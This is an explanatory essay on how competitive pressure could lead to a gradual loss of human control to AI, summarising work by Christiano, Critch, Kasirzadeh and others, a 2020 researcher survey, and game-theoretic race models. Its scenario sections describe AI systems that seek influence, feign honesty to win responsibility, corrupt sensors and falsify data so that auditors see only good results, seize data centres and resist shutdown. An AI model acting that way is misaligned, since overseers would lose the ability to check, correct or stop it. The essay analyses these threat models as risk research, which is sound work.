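# Competitive pressure and the gradual loss of human control to AI

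## What the stories claim and the terms needed to follow them

The gradual loss of human control is one of the main ways AI risk researchers think advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. It starts without any attack, as companies, governments and armies hand decisions to AI one at a time. They have a good reason for each step, because those that hold back lose ground to rivals that don't. After enough of these steps, people can no longer control what the systems do or take the decisions back, although nobody chose that result. The better-known alternative is sudden takeover, in which one AI system, or a few acting together, quickly gains power that nobody else can resist.

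The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave an early example in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm that designs batteries, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software. A fund run by an algorithm buys its shares, and its customers are now other automated firms that haul raw materials. Each replacement increases profits, and the company continues to trade and grow, but it no longer serves any human purpose.

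Alexander wasn't sure that a whole economy could end up like this. Firms exist because somebody wants what they sell, so a chain of suppliers ought to end in a human customer, and a chain of shareholders in a human owner. He could imagine people dropping out only by accident, such as when a hundred layers of companies stand between a mine and a consumer and each layer serves the next one slightly wrong. He also expected a laboratory to build superintelligent AI before such an economy could form. Later writers emphasized competition more, which doesn't depend on accidents.

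Competitive pressure is the loss of profit, market share or security that an actor suffers if it adopts AI more slowly or cautiously than its rivals. It makes actors less willing to accept a safety cost, which is the speed, money or capability they give up to keep a system supervised and its behaviour acceptable.

An invented example shows how this pressure can lead to an outcome that every participant would have voted against. Each of 100 firms can delegate some class of decisions to AI. A firm that does so gains 1 unit but causes 5 units of damage to human control, which all 100 firms share equally at 0.05 each. If no firm delegates, each ends at zero. If they all do, each gains 1 and loses 5, ending at minus 4. A firm that alone holds out still loses 4.95 because of the other 99 and gains nothing, so it does worse than if it had delegated. Its managers may understand all of this and still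 delegate. A binding rule would change the firms' incentives, and so would damage that fell mainly on the firm that caused it. Much of the disagreement about these stories is over how often either condition exists in real rivalries.

Countries face the same problem. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that some countries may really slow AI down, but will then rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. He also doubted that there would be a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and the early losses of control would look much like familiar problems such as corporate lobbying against the public interest.

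### Speed and the number of actors

Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In a slow takeoff, AI capability and its effects grow over years, so organisations deploy AI systems widely before the systems surpass people at everything. A faster takeoff leaves less time for wide deployment. Christiano thinks that if takeoff were fast enough, the same basic problems would arise inside a single AI laboratory.

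Christiano proposed a way to measure takeoff speed in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which Matthew Barnett reproduces in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one.) Otherwise, takeoff is fast. Barnett adds a third case, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100 percent. At 3 percent growth, a doubling takes about 23 years.

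"Slow" is therefore relative. Suppose that human work produces 100 units a year and grows by 3 percent annually, while AI adds 1.25 units and its contribution triples every year. Four years later, AI adds about 101 units and human work about 113. Total output has more than doubled over the four years but has not yet doubled within a single year, so this counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Yet AI has gone from about one percent of the economy to nearly half of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the terms differently. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, he defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

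The measure is also limited here because it tracks economic output rather than human control. People could lose the ability to reverse course while growth figures still look ordinary, or keep that ability during an economic boom.

The number of powerful actors is separate from speed. A multipolar situation has many powerful actors or AI systems, none of them dominant, while a unipolar one has a single dominant power. An actor turns a multipolar situation into a unipolar one by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Sudden takeover depends on such a lead, but the gradual stories don't require one. They don't all have to be slow, and the mathematician Andrew Critch tells both slow and fast multipolar stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

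The second half of that title is Critch's name for a social process that reaches the same result whichever actors carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going, and the straggler hurries to catch up. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Critch argues that competition to produce more and faster may work the same way, so shutting down or correcting one company or one AI system would not be enough to stop the process. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than holding back one member. He does not think all such processes are bad, and says competition among regulators to find better rules could be useful.

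### What a system is trying to do

The stories also depend on what the AI systems are trying to do. A system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the people it works for want. Such a system can still fail through incompetence, and the people it works for may want something that harms everyone else.

On Daniel Filan's podcast, Filan and Christiano (2021) compared a system that lacks this property to a bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison fairly good, but an ordinary firm has plenty of other people to notice one bad employee and make up for it, whereas he was describing a world in which machines do virtually all of the important cognitive work.

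A wrong aim often comes from a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people care about. Engineers can improve a system by trial and error only if they can tell quickly which attempts worked, so it is easier to train systems to pursue goals that are easy to measure. In one of Christiano's examples, it is much easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true. Institutions already favored easily measured goals before AI, and he expects machine learning to strengthen this bias because it can search through far more strategies than people can.

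Researchers divide the ways AI training can go wrong into two kinds, and a policing system can illustrate both. If a city trains an AI system to direct its police and rewards it whenever reported crime falls, the system will learn some methods that really prevent crime. But reports also fall if victims find it hard to complain, if the department hides its failures, or if citizens are too frightened to speak up, and the training rewards these outcomes just as much. Outer alignment is the degree to which the objective used in training rewards the behaviour people want. It is poor in this example because the city rewarded fewer reports of crime instead of less crime, and the system learned what was rewarded.

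Now suppose that the city fixes the objective. It pays for careful surveys of victims and rewards the system only for less actual crime. The engineers keep adjusting the system until it scores well, but a good score doesn't show what the system's goal is. A system that aims to prevent crime will score well, but so will one that aims to keep and extend its own budget and powers, for as long as good results are the way to get them. Inner alignment is the degree to which the goal a system acquires matches the objective it was trained on. In the second case it has failed, even though the objective was fine. Christiano calls this kind of system influence-seeking. It behaves well in training and use because this gains it influence, which serves its other ends. His own law-enforcement example ends with a system that abruptly starts seizing resources and defending itself against attempts to shut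 it down. He did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems.

The distinction matters because better measurement helps with the first fault but may do nothing for the second. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since falling crime figures are consistent with either. Christiano saw no clear line between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy.

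### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than the current AI boom. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Alexander collected cases, from arms races to sweatshops, in which competitors each sacrifice something they value to get ahead and all end up worse off. He used "Moloch" as a name for whatever keeps a system going when everybody hates it. Two years later, *Ascended Economy?* applied the idea to automated companies. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019) described how machine learning itself could produce the problem, through proxies and through influence-seeking systems. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) surveyed ways AI might threaten human survival, including a slippery slope from automated jobs to human extinction. Critch published his post on robust agent-agnostic processes on 31 March 2021. It prompted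 Christiano to release *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written some months before, on 7 April. Christiano wrote that society in this story handles AI more competently than he expects, but that the outcome is still worse than he expects, so the argument does not depend on everyone being foolish. In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the concern from the economy to the state and culture under the name gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over all three as AI replaces human participation in them.

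### The causal chain

The versions differ in detail, but the argument they share has five links.

1. Competition drives deployment, because an actor that delegates to AI pulls ahead and its rivals must delegate too or fall behind.
2. The systems pursue what their makers can measure, and with growing capability they find more ways to improve the measure without improving the thing it stood for.
3. Human supervision thins, because careful checking slows an organisation down and because people understand less and less of the work they are checking.
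4. People lose leverage over companies and governments that no longer need their labour or cooperation.
5. The loss becomes irreversible once people depend on the systems too heavily, or the systems are too well defended, for anyone to switch them off.

The order of the links is partly a convenience, since later links also strengthen earlier ones. An organisation that has stopped checking its systems closely will be slower to notice that a proxy no longer matches its purpose. Christiano describes another such loop in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. Today a person who deploys an AI system often has to understand the field it will work in quite well. But organisations are likely to automate the work of learning a field and fitting AI to it as well, and deploying a system will then no longer give anyone an understanding of what it is doing.

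The versions also emphasize different causes. Christiano's focuses mainly on what the systems aim at, while Critch's focuses mainly on competition. A reader who expects engineers to align individual systems therefore has an answer to much of Christiano's argument but less of Critch's.

The last link involves two more terms, "correlated automation failure" and "warning shot". A correlated automation failure is the failure of many automated systems at once, from a shared cause or because each failure triggers others. Christiano thinks a society could lose the ability to recover from one without noticing, and find out only when a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets the failures off. The best hope of acting earlier is a warning shot, an AI failure serious enough to prompt a response but small enough to recover from. But he suggests that if engineers are good at catching small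 failures, there may be no medium-sized ones, and society may never take the costly measures that only a visible accident would have justified.

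## The main versions of the story and how they differ from sudden takeover

Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* in response to the older picture of AI catastrophe as a sudden takeover. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, illustrates that picture with an example Bostrom made famous. Someone tells a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system stops people from switching it off, because it couldn't make paperclips while off, and it takes whatever resources it can reach. It would seize control whether its training rewarded the wrong thing or it picked up an unintended goal along the way.

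In the usual account of such a leap, AI systems inside a laboratory take over the work of designing better AI systems, and each generation speeds up the development of the next. People outside the laboratory notice little until a system far beyond human ability emerges into a world much like today's.

Christiano told Filan in 2021 that he found the most extreme form of this implausible, mainly on quantitative grounds. If AI productivity doubles every year while people do the research, AI systems that first match human researchers add roughly one more research team, so the next doubling still takes something like six months or a year. By then AI would already be among the most important industries in the world, with many systems in use outside the laboratory. He guessed that AI would take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete, and he thought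 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent believer in rapid takeoff, would see a good chance of it taking one month. Christiano's argument depends heavily on the first human-level systems adding only about one team. A laboratory that could run thousands of capable copies on the day it reached parity might get its next doubling much sooner.

### Christiano's two endings of 2019

Part I of *What failure looks like* describes institutions handing work to many AI systems over a period of years, with no single system taking over. The systems are trained on goals that are easy to measure. Companies train theirs to raise profits, which the systems do at first by selling people things they want, and eventually by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors own shares in ever more profitable firms, but when they try to use the money to change something, their advisers just convince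 them that they have succeeded. Legislators get laws that look effective because the AI systems behind the laws have made the underlying problems harder to see.

For a while people fix the worst cases by choosing better measures and banning particular abuses. These fixes then become too complicated for unaided people, so they hand that work to AI too, and again train it on something measurable. In the end, millions of systems with simple goals work against any large attempt at reform. Educated people still disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, since the machines' goals may not look much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Nobody has to die in this version, and human values still have a little influence on the future.

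In his conversation with Filan, Christiano compared the result to being a very rich person whose instructions never seem to produce anything. The person has money on paper but can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.

Part II adds influence-seeking systems to the same world. Christiano thought training might produce them often, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence and few would match what its developers intended. But training changes systems little by little, so it might arrive at roughly the right goal before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to have it. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

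Ordinary precautions can help such systems spread. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to get responsibility. An overseer has to understand more than a system does to catch it pretending. Once AI systems understand more than people, the overseer must also be an AI system, and its training could have produced the same fault.

For years these systems earn money for their owners and give sensible policy advice. Once society can no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, they gain more by preparing for the aftermath than by cooperating. After the collapse, the survivors face systems too sophisticated to remove. Christiano also describes a version without any destruction, in which military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect. Any response they attempt has to go through the same automated institutions.

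### The boom in which machines run the sensors

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* leaves out the influence-seeking systems and depicts people as more careful. AI systems run factories and construction sites, design new AI systems and decide which companies get investment. Investors pour money in because they fear missing out. The American defence establishment has no idea what a war would now look like, but its top priority is to keep the American boom moving as fast as China's, because a country even a few years behind might no longer matter.

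People soon lose the ability to judge a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so they judge by results. They can see that shareholders get paid, products sell and cities survive the war games. After some early frauds they add auditors, cameras and penalties, and these work. But the new factories mostly make parts for other factories, and chief executives sound as if they understand their companies only because AI assistants write their talking points. People could still shut everything down at this stage, and many are frightened enough to want to. But a country that did so alone would give up its military position, and the boom is producing beautiful homes and great products.

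In one episode, drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort in ways that nobody can trace to an owner, so every city needs automated defences. People see the danger early and respond with rules that make attacks traceable. The rules work, but they depend on surveillance and bookkeeping that other AI systems built and maintain. Nobody understands how the protection works, and people trust it because they can see that nobody is getting hurt.

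Eventually machines build and audit most of the sensors and communication links. Auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people would understand, while other auditors always report that everything is fine. Then the systems for detecting problems fail without leaving a trace in any report. AI systems corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with data that always shows good results. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. They are still trying to make the world look good to the people checking it, because that is what their training rewarded.

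Christiano considered this particular combination of events unlikely. In the story, alignment is harder than he expected, society copes better, and inner alignment is a surprisingly small problem. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these scales. If the three were independent, the chance of a world that extreme on all of them would be less than 1%. They probably aren't independent, and many variants would end just as badly, so this is not an estimate of the overall risk. Because this combination is unlikely, the story works better as a test of whether diligent repairs would be enough than as a forecast.

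He was also sceptical that society would be so competent and unified. He imagined messier stories in which AI commits fraud everywhere and the systems for correcting it fail much earlier. He thought the pace was a little fast too. In the story, a somewhat strange world changes beyond recognition in about three years, whereas he guessed it would take three to thirty. He thought a much slower version would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

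### The Production Web and the flash economy

Critch's main story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is about rivalry between firms. Software companies sell a management assistant that analyses a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that they can let it run their staff directly and even settle quarrels, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, increasingly trade with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs no outside input. One firm develops a version of the assistant that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

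Each firm is roughly trying to maximise production in its sector. Goods become cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the firms, because competition law is largely based on harm to consumers. Banks run by people process payments too slowly, so the firms switch to digital currencies and auditors can no longer trace the money. Even board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on the firms' facilities for basic needs and can't get past the defences around them. The firms no longer have a reason to please anyone, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen until people can't survive.

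Critch then changes the details. In one retelling, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Some people ask for a shutdown, but governments see no way to achieve one without a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. Because every version ends the same way, Critch recommends working on the competition as well as on the individual systems. Christiano disputes how much harm competition could do if every system really served its owner.

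The retellings are weaker evidence than they may seem, because one author imagined all these routes to the same end, and every route requires governments to fall behind eventually. Critch says it doesn't matter how or when they fall behind. A reader who thinks governments would keep up in even one major economy, and that this economy could afford the cost, has reason to doubt all three versions.

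He also tells a faster version, the "flash economy". A company releases free bargaining software, and within 60 days dozens of autonomous organisations are using it to make deals. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They win people over with free houses and favourable news coverage. In the second year, three of them begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a fight, so even at this speed no single system wins.

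### When one project pulls ahead

A slow takeoff can still produce a single winner, as in a case the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described in 2019. In his scenario, many AI systems work across the economy, misaligned to varying degrees, and each has some reason to obey the rules. One of them then gets more computing hardware than the others and puts more effort into improving itself. Its lead grows until it has a decisive strategic advantage. The end resembles sudden takeover, but the world has already changed a great deal by then.

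How likely this is depends on how much of an advantage a head start gives. Suppose AI makes research a hundred times faster, so a year brings as much progress as a century does now. If rivals still take as long to copy a discovery as they do today, a one-year lead is like having technology from a hundred years in the future. But if copying and construction also become a hundred times faster, keeping a one-year lead will be as hard as keeping a hundred-year lead would be now. The outcome will probably be somewhere in between, because research is likely to speed up more than the institutions and industries that spread its results.

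It is also unclear how large the lead has to be. Economic reasoning suggests that a project would need a sizeable share of the world's resources before it could defeat everyone else. But Hitler commanded almost none of the world's resources in 1920, and two decades later he controlled much of Europe.

### The versions compared

The table compares these cases. The original stories leave some points open, so several entries are inferences from the plots.

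| Version | Speed | Powerful systems | Kind of misalignment | Role of competition | When the loss becomes irreversible | Warning shots | Human fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Days to months | One | Outer or inner | Minor, though a race may weaken precautions | When the system's abilities leap past everyone else's | Few or none | Extinction or total loss of control |
| Flash economy | Under two years | Several | Outer: production and trade | Strong, and early benefits discourage regulation | By the second year, once facilities are well defended | Few, with little time to respond | Extinction |
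| Part I | Years | Many | Outer: measures fairly close to what people want | Strong enough to override doubts | No clear moment | Few and mild | Possible survival with little control |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Years | Many | Outer: whatever looks good to human judges | Strong, and no country can stop alone | When people can no longer check or replace the sensors | Several small ones, each followed by a repair | Death or total loss of control |
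| Production Web | Years | Many | Outer: output alone | Strongest | When firms are well defended and people depend on them | More frequent and severe | Extinction |
| Part II | Years, then an abrupt end | Many | Inner | Strong | When society can't recover from a correlated failure | Likely, unless people catch every failure while it is small | Total loss of control, perhaps extinction |
| Slow takeoff with one winner | Years | Many, then one | Outer or inner | A race between projects | When one project gains a decisive strategic advantage | Possible | As in sudden takeover |

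Part I, the 2021 story and the Production Web differ mainly in how crude the training objective is. In Part I, the training measures cover much of what people care about. In the 2021 story, systems try to make the world look good to human judges, and in the Production Web they pursue output whether or not people approve. A cruder objective should make the point of no return come sooner.

Suppose a water company's AI system is rewarded only for each litre it delivers. Once nobody can stop it, the system gains by skipping purification, because sick customers don't affect its score. If the reward also depended on laboratory tests, complaints and hospital records, the system would have to falsify all of these, and keep falsifying them, to gain from dirty water. Until it could do that, supplying clean water would be the easier way to score well.

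The system with the crude objective will also cause more visible accidents along the way, since its training penalizes fewer kinds of harm. People who see a town poisoned will normally want to switch such systems off. The story continues only if stopping would leave them worse off than carrying on, so a cruder objective requires stronger competitive pressure. The Production Web can therefore happen with less capable machines than Part I, but it requires a society under much greater pressure.

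The 2021 story is hard to place on this scale. Its accidents are more visible than those in Part I, which suggests stronger pressure to continue. But people in it also spend a lot on repairs and agree on rules and treaties, which suggests that competition leaves them some ability to respond. The outcome is worse mainly because alignment is harder.

Repairs to AI systems are most dangerous when they work only for a time. As repairs succeed on weaker systems, people gain confidence and hand over more decisions, and then the repairs fail on stronger systems. If repairs never worked, a series of accidents might frighten people into stopping.

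This reasoning assumes that people deploy AI systems before those systems can foresee the consequences of a visible accident. A more far-sighted system, even one with a very crude objective, would behave well until it no longer had to, so it would give no warning. Accidents could also make a later response harder. If AI advisers mislead a government into terrible decisions, people may trust their institutions less just when they need them to act.

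Sudden takeover requires a rapid jump in capability and a machine that can take power starting from almost nothing. The slow stories require less of the machines, because people give them factories, money and weapons. But these stories have to explain why people would keep doing this for years as evidence of danger builds up. History has examples of both restraint and persistence. Nuclear powers have held back from using their nuclear weapons in some wars where they might have brought an advantage, but countries kept burning fossil fuels for decades after scientists had evidence of climate change. AI will be more like fossil fuels if the profits come early and the damage comes late and falls mostly on other people.

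### Where gradual and sudden loss overlap

Part II takes years to develop but ends with what Christiano called "going out with a bang". The 2021 story also ends in force, although its systems never sought power for its own sake. In both, people slowly lose the means to resist, but the final event can be quick.

Christiano told Filan that how the loss of control played out would depend partly on how people responded. By default, he expected AI systems to be running most of the militaries that mattered. He pictured a gradual drift because he didn't expect people to resist very hard. If they were really unhappy and tried to turn the machines off, the result could look more like violent conflict. A long peaceful period would therefore not show that people were still in control, since it could mean that nobody had tried to take a decision back from the machines.

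Christiano noted in 2019 that if takeoff is fast enough, the same basic problems occur inside a laboratory. Its managers might judge automated research by results they can't fully check, and use automated reviewers to look for faults. Influence-seeking systems could pass those reviews just as they pass inspection in the wider economy. But far fewer people would be able to notice early failures, because a laboratory might have only its own staff to observe them, while customers, employees and officials all see something of a slow takeoff.

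### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes catastrophes by how their causes build up. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt event, caused by superintelligent AI, that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk grows out of many smaller disruptions that each weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She developed the distinction partly because researchers tend to treat existential risk as a separate subject from everyday AI harms such as disinformation and surveillance.

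Her main example is a scenario set in 2040 that she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-centred bloc. Fake media have destroyed much of people's trust in institutions and each other. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash in the blackout, riots break out, and people are too divided over what is happening to organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

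No single AI application in the MISTER scenario could have threatened humanity by itself. The disruptions begin in many places, spread between particular parts of society, such as from financial markets to politics, and become catastrophic only because they interact. In a sudden takeover, by contrast, a superintelligent system can spread its effects almost everywhere at once, and each gain in power helps it gain more.

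Accumulative risk overlaps with gradual loss of control but is a different idea. The systems in MISTER need not be misaligned in Christiano's sense, and criminals and governments do much of the damage deliberately. Unlike Part I, the scenario ends in a general collapse. It most resembles the end of Part II, where a local shock spreads through automated systems, except that nobody is in control afterward, whereas in Part II influence-seeking systems are in a position to run what remains.

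Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because the world economy recovered.

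Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity makes the account more realistic, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. But she leaves open how to set the thresholds beyond which society would stop recovering. Until researchers can estimate them, it will be hard to tell an accumulating catastrophe from a collection of serious but manageable problems.

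The distinction affects her policy recommendations. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. An agency that inspected only the most powerful models could miss most of what goes wrong in MISTER.

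### How researchers weighed the routes in 2020

Surveys about AI catastrophe have usually asked how likely one is. Scott Alexander's post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* cites a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014. People in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, and technical AI researchers put it at around 7 percent. In a survey published in 2021, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett instead asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how it had happened.

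The survey went to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. On average, respondents gave about 16 percent to a single superintelligent system that quickly takes over, 18 percent to Part I and 16 percent to Part II. War and deliberate misuse of AI together received about 26 percent, and other scenarios 25 percent. (Rounding brings the total to 101.) The medians were lower, at 10 to 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for other scenarios.

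On average, respondents thus gave Part I and Part II together about twice the share they gave sudden takeover. But this comparison mixes different outcomes, since Part II ends abruptly and the survey's wording for Part I required only that people permanently lose some of their influence over the future. Respondents also disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, while 89 percent gave 10 percent or less to at least two scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

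Since entering the field, 69 percent of these researchers had lowered their estimate for sudden takeover. Some may have done so only because they came to think another kind of catastrophe would happen first. All of them had chosen to work on AI safety or governance, so they are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed. They also answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and before Christiano and Critch published their 2021 stories, so the survey has no figures for the machine-run sensors or the Production Web.

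## Why competitors deploy systems they do not fully trust

In accounts of a gradual loss of control, informed people keep deploying AI systems that worry them because anyone who holds back loses to a competitor who doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this reasoning mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to give up.

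### A race with one winner

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

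A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, e is 0.5, and the two best teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, its score would be 0.1. The runner-up could beat that by cutting its safety level to just under 0.4. It would then have a nearly 40 percent chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of about 0.4, compared with 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, if it let the leader win. The runner-up would therefore cut its precautions, and the leader would have to cut its own to stay ahead. The cuts stop when the leader's safety level reaches 0.6. To win, the runner-up would then have to go below 0.3,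 which would give it a lower payoff than the 0.3 it gets by letting the leader win.

In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. If e is the level of enmity, cutting safety to win stops being worthwhile for the runner-up when s − Δ = s(1 − e). The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. A leader can take more precautions when its lead is longer or enmity is lower. At e = 1, the leader in the example would choose a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70 percent.

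If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). At e = 1 the leader's safety level equals its lead, so the average risk is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for two teams and 1 − 1/6 = 5/6 for five. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind.

For two teams with enmity e = 0.5, the leader is completely safe whenever its lead is at least 0.5. A smaller lead Δ has probability density 2(1 − Δ) and leaves a risk of 1 − 2Δ. Integrating the product of this density and the risk from 0 to 0.5 gives 5/12, so halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the average risk from about 67 percent to 42 percent.

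These figures depend on how much a team gains by cutting corners. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 10 and full safety still set a team back by only 1, two teams at e = 1 would face an average risk of about 10 percent, because the leader would usually be too far ahead for the other team to catch up by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, not even their own. With capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give these average risks:

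| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

In this model, the danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning without cutting its precautions, and cutting them would make its win more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut precautions. Whether it's safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters to winning.

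The result about information depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a small lead improves a country's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. When countries learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut their precautions drastically if they are close. Unless a small lead nearly decides the race, the first effect is larger, and the race is less risky than when each country knows only its own capabilities. The paper cites Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

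### When the choice comes up again and again

The race in these models ends when one competitor wins, but in scenarios of gradual loss of control, competition continues indefinitely. Many firms repeatedly decide what to hand over to AI, the firm in second place stays in business, and their combined deployments weaken human control.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of repetition. Two firms each release an AI product every quarter, and each can finish its safety checks or skip them to release early. The table gives their profits for one quarter, with firm A's first.

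| | Firm B finishes its checks | Firm B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A finishes its checks** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Firm A releases early** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by releasing early, and B is in the same position. If they play only once, both release early and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by waiting.

Now suppose that after each quarter there is an 80 percent chance of another one. Each firm finishes its checks until it catches the other skipping them, and from then on it always releases early. If both firms keep finishing their checks, each earns 3 a quarter, for an average total of 3 ÷ 0.2, or 15. A firm that cheats by skipping them earns 4 once and then 1 a quarter, for an average total of 8, so neither firm cheats. But if a firm could hide its cheating for five quarters, it would earn 4 in each of them, and its average total would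 be slightly more than 15. Restraint in a repeated game therefore depends on firms quickly noticing when their rivals cheat.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game that researchers have used to study such choices, in which two companies race each other. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and the unsafe choice also pays more in every round. From the fifth round onward, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Each unsafe choice adds to the company's risk of losing everything it has earned, including any prize.

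*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done, so their appetite for risk wasn't the whole explanation. But players in a game like this can lose only their winnings, so executives with companies to protect might be more careful.

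However, cutting corners should be more tempting in scenarios where humans lose control gradually than in the game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, because most of the damage falls on other people. In the game, the company that takes a risk bears the harm itself. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of a race with many rounds, makes the same assumption.

Laggards don't always take more risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between countries, a country that is behind waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable.

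In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. Each firm can change its speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that neither firm can gain by abandoning alone. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leading firm stops until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can persist, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

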